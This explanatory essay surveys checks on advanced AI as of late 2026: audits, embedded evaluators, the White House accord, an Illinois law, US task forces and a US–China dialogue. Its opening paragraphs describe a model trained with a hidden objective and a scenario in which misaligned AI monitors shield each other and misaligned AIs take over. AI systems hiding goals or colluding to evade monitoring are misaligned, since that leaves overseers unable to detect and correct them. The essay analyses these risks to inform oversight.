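Some evidence suggests that checks for hidden loyalties can work. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only use the model from outside, did not. The experiment was small and the teams knew to look for something wrong, but it suggests that auditors need much more access than an ordinary user has.

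Developers may want AIs to monitor other AIs, since there will be too many for people to inspect. Mohseni shows how this could fail if AIs that keep more resources for themselves spread faster. For an example where monitoring would work, suppose aligned AIs leave 10% of their resources to people, and monitors catch half of the misaligned AIs and take half of what each of those has. Misaligned AIs then lose 25% on average, more than the 10% they save by being selfish, so they die out.

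Now suppose the monitors come from the same population, and the misaligned ones don't report anybody. If 60% of the AIs are misaligned, only 40% of the monitors report misalignment, and the average penalty falls to 10%. Above 60%, misaligned AIs spread until they take over. This kind of monitoring can therefore work well for years and then fail quickly, unless some of the monitors come from outside the population they watch.

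### Restraints in place by early December 2026

| Measure | Who can enforce it | Against whom |
|---|---|---|
| **Embedded evaluators** | Mainly the companies themselves | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| **White House accord** | The companies' own boards, since it is voluntary | Six American companies |
| **Illinois' audit law** | State authorities | Developers the law covers |
| **US–China AI dialogue** | Nobody | The two governments |

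Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company and examine its systems, can warn others that the company is pulling ahead or that its models are behaving badly, but somebody else must have the power to act. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, he committed Anthropic to admitting such evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, as ANI reported that month. In November, Zvi's *AI #195* described OpenAI's new evaluators as only "somewhat embedded". A company can also withdraw a voluntary promise, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

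On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*, each company is to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of its board. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Kumari's *US AI accord* notes that it does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or a single way of testing models. The accord's text, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), leaves open the possibility of making these steps law.

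The accord now has target dates. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the companies have promised to set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. According to the White House, the companies want the independent oversight committee to meet by 31 January 2027. Until then, there will be little evidence of whether auditors can report bad news freely.

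Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force in October to coordinate federal policy. The force must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026). It has told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

A Justice Department task force, announced on 5 November, has stronger enforcement powers because the department can prosecute crimes and bring civil cases. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), its targets include foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies that break the law. Both bodies are also meant to keep the United States ahead in AI. They could restrain a company that broke the law, but they are not designed to restrain the American government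 if it gained an overwhelming lead.

Illinois law requires audits of AI developers, so a company cannot drop them just because it changes its mind. But a state has no authority over the federal government's own projects or over foreign developers that do no business in the state, and Congress could override its law.

Only the dialogue with China involves a rival government. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) that the United States and China had agreed to hold regular talks and open a channel for AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November. The channel might stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. It does not let either side inspect the other's data centres, so neither could use it to confirm that the other was holding back.
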